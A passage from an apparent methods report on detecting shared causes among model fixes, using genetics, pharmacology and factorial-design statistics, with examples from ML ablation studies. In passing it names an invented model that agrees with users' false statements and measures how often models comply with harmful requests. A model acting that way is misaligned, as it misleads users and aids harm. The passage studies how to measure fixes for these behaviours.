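Where the healthier of the two single mutants grew at 72% of the normal rate, the median error (observed growth minus predicted growth) was −0.8% for the product rule, +9.8% for the additive rule and −16.8% for the minimum rule. A geneticist who used the additive rule would find that a typical pair of mutations does less damage than expected, and might conclude that unrelated genes share a pathway. Under the minimum rule, the same pair would seem to do more damage than expected, and the geneticist might conclude that the genes belong to two pathways that compensate for each other.

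Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues found that the product rule also held for genes from different biological processes, and that no pair of processes clearly followed another rule. Among genes from the same process, results far above and far below the rule's prediction were both more common.

The errors varied widely around these medians. The middle half spanned a range 8 to 10 percentage points wide, so a single pair could easily miss the prediction by 5 points. Some of that spread is measurement noise. Even with a well-tested rule, a small shortfall for one pair of fixes would mean little.

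Fuentes Valenzuela and colleagues also asked why growth rates should multiply. In the simpler of their two models, a cell needs both metabolism and protein production, and it shifts resources towards whichever is impaired. If *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the growth rates of the single mutants relative to normal, the model implies

1/*W*₁₂ = 1/*W*₁ + 1/*W*₂ − 1

Two mutations that each cut growth to 80% should together cut it to 66.7%, which is closer to the product rule's 64% than to the additive rule's 60% or the minimum rule's 80%. If the cell could not shift its resources, the model would follow the minimum rule instead. Two helpful mutations that each raised growth to 120% would together raise it to 150%, more than any of the three rules predicts. The yeast data offer no test of this, because the analysis kept only harmful mutations.

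AI safety seems to have no rule for combining gains with comparable support, and the yeast result does not transfer to language models. Developers could run a similar test. With twenty fixes, testing the original model, each fix alone and all 190 pairs would take 211 configurations. Fixes that only change prompts or activations need no retraining.

The harder problem is the assumption that most pairs are unrelated. This is reasonable for random yeast genes, but twenty fixes for one failure may well have a lot in common. If most of them acted on the same defect, the rule that best predicted the typical pair's combined gain would already include that overlap, and a shared cause would look normal. A developer would have to calibrate the rule on pairs that other evidence had already shown to be separate. Yeast researchers could use a catalogue of gene functions to find such pairs, but AI developers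 have no equivalent for defects.

### When one curve bends every result

A rule can also fail because something downstream of both fixes makes the results nonlinear. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) illustrates this with an invented study of runners preparing for a five-kilometre race. Registering three months ahead rather than one week adds two training runs a week, and running with a friend adds one. A late registrant who runs alone trains twice a week and finishes in 30 minutes. Having a friend cuts that to 25 minutes, registering early cuts it to 23, and both together cut it to 22. The friend saves a late registrant five minutes but an early registrant only one, though the friend adds one training run in both cases. The shortfall arises because extra training does less for someone who already trains a lot, not because the stopwatch is inaccurate.

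Geneticists call this pattern *global epistasis*. Each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait *φ*. *Mount Fuji's stubby peak* writes the measured result as *F* = *g*(*φ*), where *g* is a curve. A language model could work similarly if its choice between agreeing with a user and correcting the user depended on the total of many separate influences. Every effective fix would then act on this total, so two fixes that act on it need not share a cause. Calling the total a defect wouldn't help the developer understand why the model fails.

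Sailer and Harms (2017), in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps*, showed how misleading such a curve can be. They simulated five mutations whose effects on a hidden trait simply added, and then converted the trait *P* into a measured value with a curve that flattens as *P* rises:

measured value = 3*P* / (1 + 2*P*)

On this curve, contributions of 0.3 and 0.4 to the hidden trait give measured values of 0.56 and 0.67 separately. Together they give 0.88, well short of the 1.23 obtained by adding the separate values. When Sailer and Harms analysed their simulated data as if the scale were linear, they found apparent interactions among up to four mutations, though the simulation contained none.

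To correct for this, they plotted each measured value against the value expected from adding up the mutations' average effects. A curved scale bends all the points into one arc, while specific interactions scatter individual points away from it. Fitting and straightening the arc leaves the scatter to be analysed. In a simulation with both a curve and real interactions, the estimated interactions correlated well with the true ones after straightening (*R*² = 0.93) but poorly without it (*R*² = 0.24).

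Sailer and Harms then applied the method to seven published data sets, most of which covered every combination of five or six mutations. Five had curved scales, three with diminishing returns and two with increasing returns. The curve explained part of the apparent interaction in most cases, but interactions among three or more mutations remained in all seven data sets after the correction and accounted for 2.2% to 31% of the variation.

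In a data set on a bacterial enzyme that breaks down antibiotics, two large pairwise interactions almost disappeared. The curve there may have arisen because the original researchers converted resistance measurements into fitness by assuming an exponential distribution. A developer who turns a judge's rankings into scores could introduce a curve in the same way.

A developer with only two fixes cannot use this method. Two fixes give four failure rates and therefore only one measurement of departure from additivity, which either a curve or an interaction could explain. Testing five fixes in all combinations would give 32 rates, enough to start distinguishing a curved trend from scatter. Newer software such as *MoCHI* estimates the curve and the interactions together, but one demonstration used 3,072 variants of a segment of a human gene.

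A flexible enough curve will absorb every interaction, so Sailer and Harms recommend the simplest one that fits. Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024), in *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, add that there should be an independent reason to expect a curve. In many of the protein data sets they discuss, the measured quantity was already an energy, and there was no biochemical reason to expect a curve. They argue that fitting one in such cases can give a distorted picture of the biology.

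Diminishing returns also have other sources. *Global epistasis on fitness landscapes* (Diaz-Colunga, Skwara and colleagues, 2023) points out that they would appear even if every combination of mutations had a random fitness, because adding a mutation to the fittest combination could not improve it and adding one to the least fit could not make it worse. Measurement error has a similar effect, because a model that scored well partly by luck will seem to gain less from its next fix, even with no curve and no shared defect.

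### Interactions that no change of scale can remove

Some interactions remain under any such curve. *On interpretation of interactions* (Loftus, 1978) identifies them, assuming only that the curve is *monotone*, meaning that the measured value always moves in the same direction as the hidden one. They are *crossovers*, in which the direction of one factor's effect depends on the other factor. If fix B lowered the failure rate by itself but raised it when A was present, no rescaling could make those two effects equal, because one is a fall and the other a rise. If each fix helps whether or not the other is present, some rescaling can always make B's effect the same with and without A.

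The +15 in the invented example is removable in this sense. A scale that makes fix B's effect the same with and without A has to count the step from 20% to 19% as heavily as the step from 40% to 24%. The logarithm of (rate − 18.67) is such a scale, because

(40 − 18.67) / (24 − 18.67) = (20 − 18.67) / (19 − 18.67) = 4

A and B do not interact at all on that scale. The developer cannot tell from the mathematics alone whether the scale is sensible, but can investigate whether 18.67% of the prompts counted as failures whatever the model did. If they did, the scale would be sensible.

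A joint rate of exactly 20%, which nested cures would produce, is the clearest numerical sign of a shared cause, but it is only borderline evidence on this test. Fix B would then have no effect in the presence of A, and rescaling cannot turn no effect into an effect, so it cannot make the gains add. Garcia-Marques and colleagues advise caution with such cases because they depend on an effect being exactly zero, and sampling error or a floor can make a small effect look like zero.

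They also offer a quick check. A two-by-two experiment yields two main effects and an interaction, and a change of scale can always remove the smallest of the three. For the invented model, the main effects are 12.5 and 8.5 points and the interaction, halved for comparison, is 7.5, so rescaling could remove it. If A and B together had left 22%, so that adding B to A did harm, these would be 11, 7 and 9, and no rescaling could remove the interaction.

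Knowing roughly how the curve bends helps. If success rates flatten as the hidden quantity improves, the combined gain from unrelated fixes will be smaller than the sum of their separate gains. The curve can't produce the opposite pattern, so a combined gain larger than the sum would also be larger on the hidden scale. But a developer looking for a shared cause is usually trying to interpret a shortfall, which such a curve can produce even when the fixes are unrelated.

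### The interaction coefficient in a logistic regression

Researchers who study yes-or-no outcomes often estimate interactions with *logistic regression*, a model in which effects add in log-odds. Its interaction coefficient measures departures from additivity only on that scale. *Interaction terms in logit and probit models* (Ai and Norton, 2003) warns that the interaction in the outcome's probability can have the opposite sign from the coefficient.

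Suppose the invented pair had left a failure rate of 8%. In percentage points, the interaction is 8 − 20 − 24 + 40 = +4, so the joint gain is 4 points smaller than the sum of the separate gains. In log-odds, additivity predicts a failure rate of 10.6%, so the joint gain is larger than expected and the interaction coefficient is −0.31. The two scales give opposite signs for any joint failure rate between 4% and 10.6%. In *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, Norton, Wang and Ai cite a review of 72 economics articles that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly. For two fixes that are either present or absent, the simple remedy is to convert the regression's predictions back into four failure rates and take the difference between differences.

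Whether to measure an interaction by the coefficient or in probabilities depends on the question. Simonsohn (2017), in *Interactions in Logit Regressions*, imagines a school that texts parents when a student misses homework. If the school wants to know whether the texts produce more A grades, it matters that the best students would have earned an A anyway, and the interaction should be measured in probabilities. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are, that ceiling obscures changes in involvement, and he recommends the coefficient.

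A search for a shared defect resembles the second case, but his advice works only if unrelated fixes add in log-odds. If two fixes follow the product rule and leave 12%, the regression will have an interaction coefficient of +0.14 even though the fixes do not interact under that rule.

### Floors and faulty graders

A *floor* is a failure rate that the test cannot register anything below. Some test prompts may be faulty, for instance because the user's supposed error is actually correct. The grader, whether a person or another model, may also mark good answers as failures. If it catches every real failure but wrongly flags a share *q* of the good answers, then

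measured rate = *q* + (1 − *q*) × true rate

This is a straight line, so it shrinks all gains by the same factor and cannot create an interaction in percentage points. It does upset the product rule, which assumes that failures could fall to zero. When two unrelated fixes each remove a random share of the real failures, the measured rate with both depends on the grader:

| Good answers wrongly flagged | Expected measured rate with both fixes |
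|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 10% | 14.7% |
| 15% | 16.8% |
| 18.7% | 19% |

The last row is the scale that removed the interaction earlier. With that grader, fix A would remove 94% of the real failures and fix B 75%, so even unrelated fixes would overlap heavily. An error rate of 18.7% would be high, but even a 10% rate would account for more than a third of the gap between 12% and 19%. To measure *q*, the developer can run the grader on answers that people have carefully confirmed to be good, preferably separately for each version of the model, because *q* may differ between versions. For example, if the new instruction makes answers wordier and the grader penalizes wordy answers, a single correction will not work.

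Floors can hide interactions as well as create them. In *Rate of forgetting is independent of initial degree of learning*, an experiment on memory, 9 of the 20 people who had studied the material only twice scored zero after a week. The paper acknowledges that this floor may have hidden faster forgetting, since people who score zero cannot show further loss.

Wagenmakers and colleagues regard floors and ceilings as the most noticeable cases of a wider problem. Their example uses response times that are not near any limit. In a standard model of decision-making, slowing from 300 to 350 milliseconds reflects a much larger change in the quality of the evidence than slowing from 600 to 650. So it is not enough to check that the failure rate is well above zero.

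### Doubling one fix

A developer can learn what a shared cause would look like on a particular test by combining a fix with itself. The idea comes from pharmacology, which has two competing rules for predicting the effect of combined drugs. One of them, *Bliss independence*, assumes that the drugs act independently and is the same as the random-share rule.

*Loewe additivity* treats drugs as interchangeable. If two tablets of drug A or four tablets of drug B relieve the same pain, one tablet of A with two of B should relieve it too. In general, doses *a* and *b* produce a given effect together when

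*a*/*A* + *b*/*B* = 1

where *A* and *B* are the doses that would produce that effect alone.

Advocates of Loewe's rule point to the *sham combination*, in which an experimenter unknowingly combines a drug with itself. A drug cannot interact with itself, so a sound rule should predict exactly what a double dose does. Loewe's rule always passes this test, while Bliss's often fails. Nyhoegen, Bonhoeffer and Uecker (2024), in *The many dimensions of combination therapy*, went back to the original papers and found that Bliss meant his rule for drugs with different targets, while Loewe meant his for drugs with the same target. A later simulation of drugs binding to their targets supported that division. Tang and colleagues, however, say little is known about whether these mechanistic justifications hold in reality, and they would use either rule only to pick out combinations for further study.

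For the invented model, a dose of fix A could be a fixed number of training examples, and a double dose would add the same number of new examples of the same kind. If fix B repairs the same defect and can substitute for A, it should behave like the dose of A that leaves 24% by itself. The prediction for the pair then depends on how A's effect grows with its dose.

| Effect of increasing fix A | Rate with A doubled | Rate with A and B if B acts like more of A |
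|---|---|---|
| Each dose removes another 20 points | 0% | 4% |
| Each dose halves the remaining failures | 10% | 12% |
| The effect levels off after one dose | 19% | between 19% and 20% |

A shared defect can produce the same results as separate causes, random shares or nested cures. In the first row, the pair does better than the 12% that Bliss independence predicts, so a pharmacologist using that rule would say the fixes reinforce each other. In the second row, the Bliss and Loewe rules make the same prediction, and the joint failure rate cannot show whether the fixes have one target or two.

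The observed 19% fits only the last row. If doubling A leaves about 19%, B does no more than extra A would. If doubling A leaves 10%, more training still helps but the new instruction does not, so B is not a substitute for A. B may interfere with A, or it may fix only the easy cases that A has already fixed. To work out the prediction in the last column, the developer should test A at several doses, including one small enough to leave 24%.

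### Adding a fix that acts elsewhere

Doubling A cannot show whether A is exhausted or the test has a floor, because the rate would stay near 19% either way. To tell which is true, the developer needs a fix C that is known to act on something else. Suppose the model agrees with some errors because it does not know the relevant facts, and C teaches it those facts. A separate quiz in which no user states an opinion could confirm that C adds knowledge and that A does not. If A and C together still leave 19%, the test probably has a floor, and the result for A and B is weak evidence of a shared cause. If A and C leave 12%, the test had room for an improvement that B did not produce.

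The comparison is most useful if the developer adjusts C until it leaves 24% by itself, the same as B. Suppose each fix adds a fixed amount to a hidden quantity, and the failure rate is some monotone function of the total. B and C must then add equal amounts, because they produce the same rate alone. Adding either one to A must also produce the same rate, whatever the shape of the curve. If A with B left 19% and A with C left 12%, no choice of scale could remove the difference. That result would rule out every explanation of this kind, including a floor that applies equally to all versions of the model.

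That result would still not show whether B overlaps with A or C works unusually well with A. Testing A with several fixes of matched strength would help settle this. If most of those pairs left about 12% and only the pair with B left 19%, the shortfall would be specific to A and B.

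## Designing the experiment

Each combination of fixes tested is one *cell* of the experiment, and a new cell can require training another model. Four fixes make 16 combinations, counting the model with no fix, so developers often test only some of them. Which combinations they test determines whether they can detect an overlap between fixes.

| Design | Runs for four fixes | Runs for *k* fixes | What it measures |
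|---|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time: no fix, then each fix alone | 5 | *k* + 1 | Each fix's gain by itself |
| Leave one out: all fixes, then all but one | 5 | *k* + 1 | What each fix adds to all the others |
| Cumulative: add the fixes one after another | 5 | *k* + 1 | What each fix adds to those before it, in one order |
| No fix, each fix alone, all fixes, all but one | 10 | 2*k* + 2 | Whether a fix gains less in company than alone |
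| No fix, each fix alone, every pair | 11 | 1 + *k* + *k*(*k* − 1)/2 | How each pair interacts when the other fixes are absent |
| All combinations | 16 | 2*ᵏ* | Every interaction, including those among three or more fixes |

### Why five runs cannot reveal an overlap

Calculating the interaction between two fixes requires four failure rates: with neither fix, with each fix alone, and with both. The five-run designs never measure all four for any pair. If the developer has only fixes A and B from the invented example, each of these designs measures three of the rates, and some value of the fourth would make the gains add perfectly.

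| Design | Rates measured | Missing rate | Value at which the gains would add | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add one at a time | neither 40%, A 20%, B 24% | both | 4% | 19% |
| Leave one out | both 19%, A 20%, B 24% | neither | 25% | 40% |
| Cumulative, A first | neither 40%, A 20%, both 19% | B alone | 39% | 24% |

Leaving one out is especially misleading here, because it makes both fixes look weak.

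Even if four fixes interact only in pairs, there are 11 unknowns: the original failure rate, four separate gains and six pairwise interactions. Determining them takes at least 11 runs, so the 10-run design is one run short.

The 10-run design can still warn the developer that fixes interact, because it measures each fix's gain both alone and on top of all the others. If only pairs interact, the difference between those two gains is the sum of the fix's interactions with the other three. Suppose A removes 20 points alone and 5 when the developer adds it last. The missing 15 points could all come from an overlap with B, or 5 could come from each of B, C and D. Interactions can also cancel. If A overlapped with B by 15 points and reinforced C by 15, its gain would be the same in both tests and the developer would get no warning. This is called a Cotter design, and users of the statistics software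 JMP have to change a setting to see it listed.

### One experiment read in several ways

Chong (2026), in *Post-Generation Verification Dominates Retrieval Optimization*, tested all 16 combinations of four features in a system that looks up passages in long documents before answering a question. A *completeness check* looks for parts of the question that the draft answer missed, and retrieves more text if it finds any. *Table-of-contents retrieval* finds relevant sections by their headings. *Agentic search* splits the question into smaller ones, and *section expansion* fetches neighbouring passages. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 5. Because results are available for every combination, we can see what a researcher would have concluded from testing only some of them.

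| Feature | Gain alone | Gain when added last | Average gain over all 16 cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness check | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.39 |
| Table-of-contents retrieval | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Agentic search | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| Section expansion | 0.02 | 0.01 | −0.01 |

The four features' separate gains sum to 1.20 points, but all four together gained only 0.75. A researcher who tested each feature only on its own would miss the shortfall. In a cumulative test, table-of-contents retrieval would have raised the score by 0.29 points if it were added first, but lowered it by 0.02 if it were added right after the completeness check.

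The 10-run design provides the first two columns of the table. The completeness check's effect was 0.47 points smaller alongside the other fixes than alone, and the effect of table-of-contents retrieval was 0.24 points smaller. The two fixes may overlap, but if they overlapped only with each other, these losses should have been equal.

Testing the features only in pairs would have suggested that the completeness check's gains overlap more with those of agentic search than with those of table-of-contents retrieval. With the other two features off, the check and agentic search together gained 0.46 less than the sum of their separate gains, while the check and table-of-contents retrieval gained 0.32 less. Averaged over all 16 combinations of features, however, the shortfall was 0.14 with agentic search and 0.24 with table-of-contents retrieval.

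Noise is a likely reason for the disagreement. If one run has a standard deviation of *σ*, an interaction calculated from four cells has a standard error of 2*σ*. In a full 16-cell experiment, every cell contributes to every interaction, and the standard error falls to *σ*. The average score for each of Chong's cells had a standard error of about 0.1, so the shortfall of 0.46 had a standard error of about 0.2. The estimate of 0.24 is more precise, but Chong calls that overlap only suggestive. It was the only one of 11 interactions whose confidence interval excluded zero, and it shrank when other AI judges scored the answers.

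### A safety ablation in a single order

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a cumulative ablation to measure how changes to training data affect safety. They trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters, then trained them further on school maths problems, because even harmless extra training can undo earlier safety training. They then measured the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests a model complied with.

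| Training data | Attack success rate | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% | |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% | +5.0 |
| Plus less safe text, rewritten to explain its risks | 33.6% | −10.2 |
| Plus dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% | −8.5 |
| Plus moral education texts | 20.0% | −5.1 |

The paper says that moral education "brings the largest gain", but it adds the smallest of the three reductions. The last row has the lowest rate because it includes everything above it.

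How much each addition lowers the rate also depends on the order. Maini and colleagues made the moral education texts by rewriting the refusal dialogues, so the two additions might well teach the model some of the same things. Together they lowered the rate by 13.6 points. The refusal dialogues were added first and accounted for 8.5 of those points, but the moral education texts might have accounted for most of them had they come first.

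One more model would help settle whether the gains from refusals and moral education add, because the published sequence already includes three of the four combinations. The missing model would be trained on the safe and rewritten text plus moral education, without the refusals. If its attack success rate were 28.5%, the two gains would add. If it were about 20%, the refusals would contribute nothing once the moral education texts were included. The sequence also doesn't show whether the filtering step, which raised the attack success rate on its own, helps or harms the final model.

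### Running half of the combinations

Testing every combination takes 32 cells for five fixes and 1,024 for ten, but each run counts towards the estimate for every fix. With four fixes, eight of the 16 cells include fix A and eight do not, and the same is true for B, C and D. To estimate the separate gains as precisely by adding one fix at a time, a developer would have to run each of the five cells eight times, for a total of 40 runs instead of 16.

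Clinical researchers use factorial trials for the same reason. *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* describes IMPROVE-2, a trial of seven components of a depression treatment. The trial needed 632 participants to detect a small main effect of any component. Seven separate trials with the same power would have needed about 632 participants each.

A *fractional factorial* experiment keeps this balance but runs only some of the cells. With four fixes, a developer can run the eight cells that contain an even number of fixes: none, each of the six pairs, and all four. Each fix then appears in half the cells.

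The drawback is *aliasing*, which means that two effects produce the same contrast between the tested cells. To estimate the interaction between A and B, the developer compares cells where A and B match (both present or both absent) with cells where they differ. But in these eight cells, A and B match exactly when C and D match, so the comparison for C and D uses the same two groups, and its result is the sum of both interactions. Repeating the runs gives a more precise estimate of the sum but does not separate the two interactions.

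*The 2k-p Fractional Factorial Designs Part I* (Box and Hunter, 1961) gives an example with four factors. The first eight runs gave an estimate of −1.6 for the sum of two interactions, one between factors 1 and 2 and the other between factors 3 and 4. The other eight runs gave +0.8 for the first interaction minus the second. Solving the two equations gives −0.4 for factors 1 and 2, and −1.2 for factors 3 and 4. An experimenter who stopped after eight runs and attributed the whole −1.6 to factors 1 and 2 would have overstated that interaction fourfold.

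Box and Hunter classify designs by their *resolution*, which indicates which effects are aliases of each other:

- **Resolution III:** main effects are mixed with pairwise interactions.
- **Resolution IV:** main effects are separate from pairwise interactions, but some pairwise interactions are mixed with each other.
- **Resolution V:** main effects and pairwise interactions are all separate, but pairwise interactions are mixed with interactions among three factors.

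A resolution IV design is adequate for finding out which fixes work, but a developer needs a resolution V design to find out which pairs overlap, or a good reason to believe that the aliased pair does not interact.

In *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave an AI coding agent four aids for writing a scientific simulator's input files: a search tool, a page of notes, a validator that the agent could call while working, and a final check that stopped it from finishing with an invalid file. They chose the eight-cell design because testing the aids one at a time could miss two that help only in combination, and they ran it three times.

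The validator and the final check apply the same test to the file, so they are the obvious candidates for an overlap. But their interaction is aliased with the one between the search tool and the notes, so the experiment can estimate only the sum of the two. Using average scores from the tasks for which Ho and colleagues ran all eight cells, that sum is about 0.004, where a perfect file scores 1. Perhaps neither pair interacts, or an overlap in one pair cancels a reinforcement in the other.

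### Five changes to a small language model

Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, used a resolution V design to test five published improvements to language models. The small baseline model had about 51 million parameters and trained on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The changes were:

- **Experts:** most layers contain many small subnetworks, and each token uses only a few of them.
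- **Muon:** a different optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.
- **Hybrid:** six of the eight attention layers, which let the model draw on earlier words, give way to a cheaper kind of memory.
- **Normalisation:** extra steps keep the numbers inside the network at a steady scale.
- **Gate:** a learned filter on the output of each attention layer. Sengupta paid for its parameters by making other parts of the network narrower.

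Five changes make 32 combinations. Sengupta ran the 16 that contain an odd number of changes, each with two *seeds*, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. The outcome was loss, measured in nats, and lower is better. On average, experts lowered the loss by 0.098 nats, Muon by 0.051, the hybrid by 0.037 and normalisation by 0.019. The gate raised it by 0.002, which is within the margin of error.

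Six pairwise interactions were larger than the margin of error. Sengupta reports half the difference between differences, so the table shows twice his figures to match the definition used in the invented example. As before, a positive number means a shortfall.

| Pair | Interaction (nats) | Aliased with the interaction among |
|---|---|---|
| Muon and hybrid | +0.024 | gate, normalisation, experts |
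| Gate and Muon | +0.023 | normalisation, experts, hybrid |
| Normalisation and experts | −0.022 | gate, Muon, hybrid |
| Muon and experts | −0.018 | gate, normalisation, hybrid |
| Gate and experts | −0.014 | Muon, normalisation, hybrid |
| Gate and normalisation | −0.010 | Muon, experts, hybrid |

If the three-way interactions are negligible, the hybrid lowers the loss by 0.049 nats without Muon but by only 0.024 with it. The choice of scale does not easily explain this difference. Even if only 1 nat of the loss were avoidable, and each change removed a fixed share of what remained, the combined gain from Muon and the hybrid would be only about 0.003 nats less than the sum of their separate gains. The pair is therefore a reasonable candidate for a shared cause, though the two changes could also interfere with each other.

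The gate shows why testing a change alone is not enough. When Sengupta added it to the baseline model, the loss fell by 0.019 nats, about as much as normalisation achieved on average. Across the 16 combinations, the benefit disappeared. Someone who tested the gate alone would have kept it. The experiment cannot show which of the other changes made it redundant.

The gate also gives a reason to doubt that the three-way and four-way interactions are negligible. If they were, the gate's effect alone would equal its average effect minus its four halved pairwise interactions. For the seed on which Sengupta tested it alone, that is

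0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007

The measured effect was −0.019. The gap of about 0.02 nats is roughly four times the usual chance variation between runs, by Sengupta's estimate. Some of the higher-order interactions are therefore probably real, and the labels in the left column of the table are less certain than they look.

### What the second seed revealed

With one seed, Sengupta had 16 results and 16 quantities to estimate, so he had no data left to measure noise. He first used Lenth's method, a standard workaround that assumes most effects are zero and treats their typical size as noise. It gave an estimated standard deviation of about 0.020 nats for the loss across identical runs. The standard deviation measured from repeated runs was 0.0036 nats, less than a fifth as large.

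Lenth's method overestimated the noise because many of the effects were real. By its estimate, only experts, Muon and the hybrid had a detectable effect. The repeated runs also confirmed an effect of normalisation and several interactions. A developer who relied on the single seed could have wrongly concluded that the gains were additive, because the experiment was not sensitive enough to detect the interactions.

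Sengupta's 32 training runs could instead have covered all 32 combinations once. The estimates would have been just as precise, and no interaction would have been an alias of another. But the experiment would again have had no direct measure of noise. Running one combination four more times, for a total of 36 runs, would provide a rough measure. That would probably be a better use of the budget for a developer looking for shared causes, because the aliases are the main obstacle to interpreting Sengupta's results.

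The model with experts had about 161 million parameters, three times as many as the baseline, so its gain may come partly from its size. Sengupta's results also come from small models with short training, and such changes can rank differently at larger scales.

### Why interactions need more data

An interaction is harder to measure than a main effect. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, gives a rule of thumb in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). Suppose an experiment has *N* results, divided equally among four cells, and individual results have a standard deviation of *σ*. A main effect is the difference between two averages, each based on *N*/2 results, so its standard error is

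√(*σ*²/(*N*/2) + *σ*²/(*N*/2)) = 2*σ*/√*N*

An interaction combines four averages, each based on *N*/4 results, so its standard error is

√(4 × *σ*²/(*N*/4)) = 4*σ*/√*N*

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice the main effect's. If the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the main effect's. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times as many results.

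An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect has only a 10% chance of detecting such an interaction. The few interaction estimates that reach statistical significance will average more than three times the true size.

The factor of 16 applies when the interaction is half as large as the main effect. Gelman notes that the factor is 4 if they are equal, and that both need the same sample size if the interaction is twice as large. Complete overlap produces the last case. If fix B removed 16 points without A and none with A, its main effect would be 8 points and the interaction would be 16. In the invented example, the interaction of 15 points is larger than either main effect (12.5 and 8.5), so it is relatively easy to detect.

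Detecting partial overlaps requires much larger samples. For a clinical trial with a main effect of 0.3 standard deviations, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* gives a sample size of 664 to detect an interaction of 0.6 and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

Some advice on factorial experiments seems to contradict this, but it describes Gelman's easiest case. *most multifactor intervetions have interactions* (2020) quotes a claim that interactions and main effects have equal statistical power when their regression coefficients are the same size. The claim is correct under *effect coding*, which records each fix as −1 when absent and +1 when present. Equal coefficients then mean that the interaction, measured as a difference between differences, is twice as large as the main effect.

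### Prompts and training runs

Suppose the developer tests each of the four invented models on 500 different prompts. The variance of a failure rate *p* is *p*(1 − *p*)/500, and the variances of the four rates add, so the standard error of the interaction is

√((0.40 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.76 + 0.19 × 0.81) / 500) = 0.038

The standard error is 3.8 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point interaction runs from about 7.5 to 22.5 points. There is clearly a shortfall, but its size is uncertain.

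The developer can reduce the standard error without running more prompts by giving all four models the same 500 prompts, because differences in difficulty between prompts then largely cancel. If each fix can correct the responses to the same 15 prompts in 100, and no other prompt contributes to the interaction, the standard error falls to 1.6 points.

These figures cover only the luck of which prompts are in the test. Training involves chance as well, and two models trained in the same way with different seeds will have different failure rates. Suppose those rates have a standard deviation of 3 points. With *r* training runs in each cell, this source alone gives the interaction a standard error of

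√(4 × 3²/*r*) = 6/√*r*

The result is 6 points with one run per cell and 3 points with four runs. The next table combines both sources of error, assuming each run has its own set of prompts.

| Training runs per cell | Prompts per run | Standard error of the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 6.1 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 6.0 points |
| 4 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 16 | 500 | 1.8 points |

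Adding prompts soon stops helping because every prompt in a cell goes to the same trained model. If the model with fix A happened to train unusually well, its failure rate will be low whether it is tested on 500 prompts or 50,000. More prompts measure that one model more precisely, but the experiment is meant to estimate fix A's effect in general. Four training runs tested on 500 prompts each use 2,000 answers per cell and give a better estimate of that effect than one run tested on 50,000.

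The developer can test some fixes without training extra models. Fix B, for example, changes only the instructions, so the developer can test each trained model with and without it. Subtracting one result from the other cancels any random variation that affects both equally. The developer still needs several models with fix A and several without it, because B's effect may vary from one training run to the next.

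### Keeping the comparison fair

Unequal tuning can create a shortfall. Suppose a developer tries ten learning rates (training step sizes) for fix A and ten strengths for another fix, then combines the two at the settings that worked best separately. The combination may need gentler settings. If ten attempts at tuning the pair would have lowered its failure rate from 19% to 15%, 4 of the 15 points of interaction came from unequal tuning. Each cell should therefore get the same number of tuning attempts, on prompts that are not part of the final test. Sengupta chose one learning rate for each optimiser and did not tune each combination separately, so some of his interactions may reflect settings that suited certain combinations better.

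The developer also has to confirm that each fix was active. If a fix silently fails to load when another is present, it will look completely redundant. Ho and colleagues found that the final check had never loaded in their early runs because of mistakes in the configuration file and launch script. They also once offered the agent its notes through a lookup tool, which worked but which the agent never used. In *ABLATOR*, Fostiropoulos and Itti (2023) built software to prevent such errors after finding that mistakes early in an experiment carry through to the analysis. They used it for an ablation study of 2,337 models, far too many to check by hand.

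When both fixes involve training, their order may matter, as researchers have found in some language models. The later fix can partly undo the earlier one, causing a shortfall that has nothing to do with a shared defect. The developer can check for this by training one model with A before B and another with B before A. This raises the number of cells from four to five for two fixes, but from 16 to 65 for four, so testing order is practical only for pairs that already look suspicious. If the two orders give very different failure rates, no single interaction describes the pair.

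Finally, the developer should write down which interactions the experiment will test before running it. Four fixes have 11 possible interactions: six between pairs, four among three fixes and one among all four. Even if none were real, testing them all at the usual 5% threshold would produce at least one false positive about 43% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Chong planned tests of the four main effects only, which is partly why the overlap between the completeness check and table-of-contents retrieval remains a suggestion. A new experiment would be much more convincing if the developer chose this pair in advance.

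Plans for large experiments often change, and a written plan lets readers see how. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) preregistered a fractional design with 242 configurations but completed only 167, because of limited access to a commercial model and database problems. The researchers reported these reasons and which part of the design was missing. They also checked the aliases and found no correlation above 0.30 between any three-factor interaction and any pairwise one. The completed runs were enough to estimate all 28 planned pairwise interactions, though less precisely than the original design would have.

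## Estimating the interaction and dividing up the gains

A developer with results from all four cells can find the interaction by subtraction. A regression gives the same number and extends easily to more fixes, repeated training runs and standard errors. Researchers also use several other methods to divide a combined gain into parts. Most of these measure something other than the interaction, and some give zero overlap for two fixes that overlap almost completely.

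### The regression equation

Let *a* be 1 if the model has fix A and 0 if it does not, and let *b* do the same for fix B. The equation for the invented model is

failure rate = 40 − 20*a* − 16*b* + 15*ab*

The product *ab* is 1 only when both fixes are present, so its coefficient is the interaction. With both fixes, the equation gives 40 − 20 − 16 + 15 = 19. The coefficient of −20 is A's effect when B is absent, not A's main effect, which is a drop of 12.5 points.

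Under effect coding (−1 for absent, +1 for present), the same four rates give a different equation:

failure rate = 25.75 − 6.25*a* − 4.25*b* + 3.75*ab*

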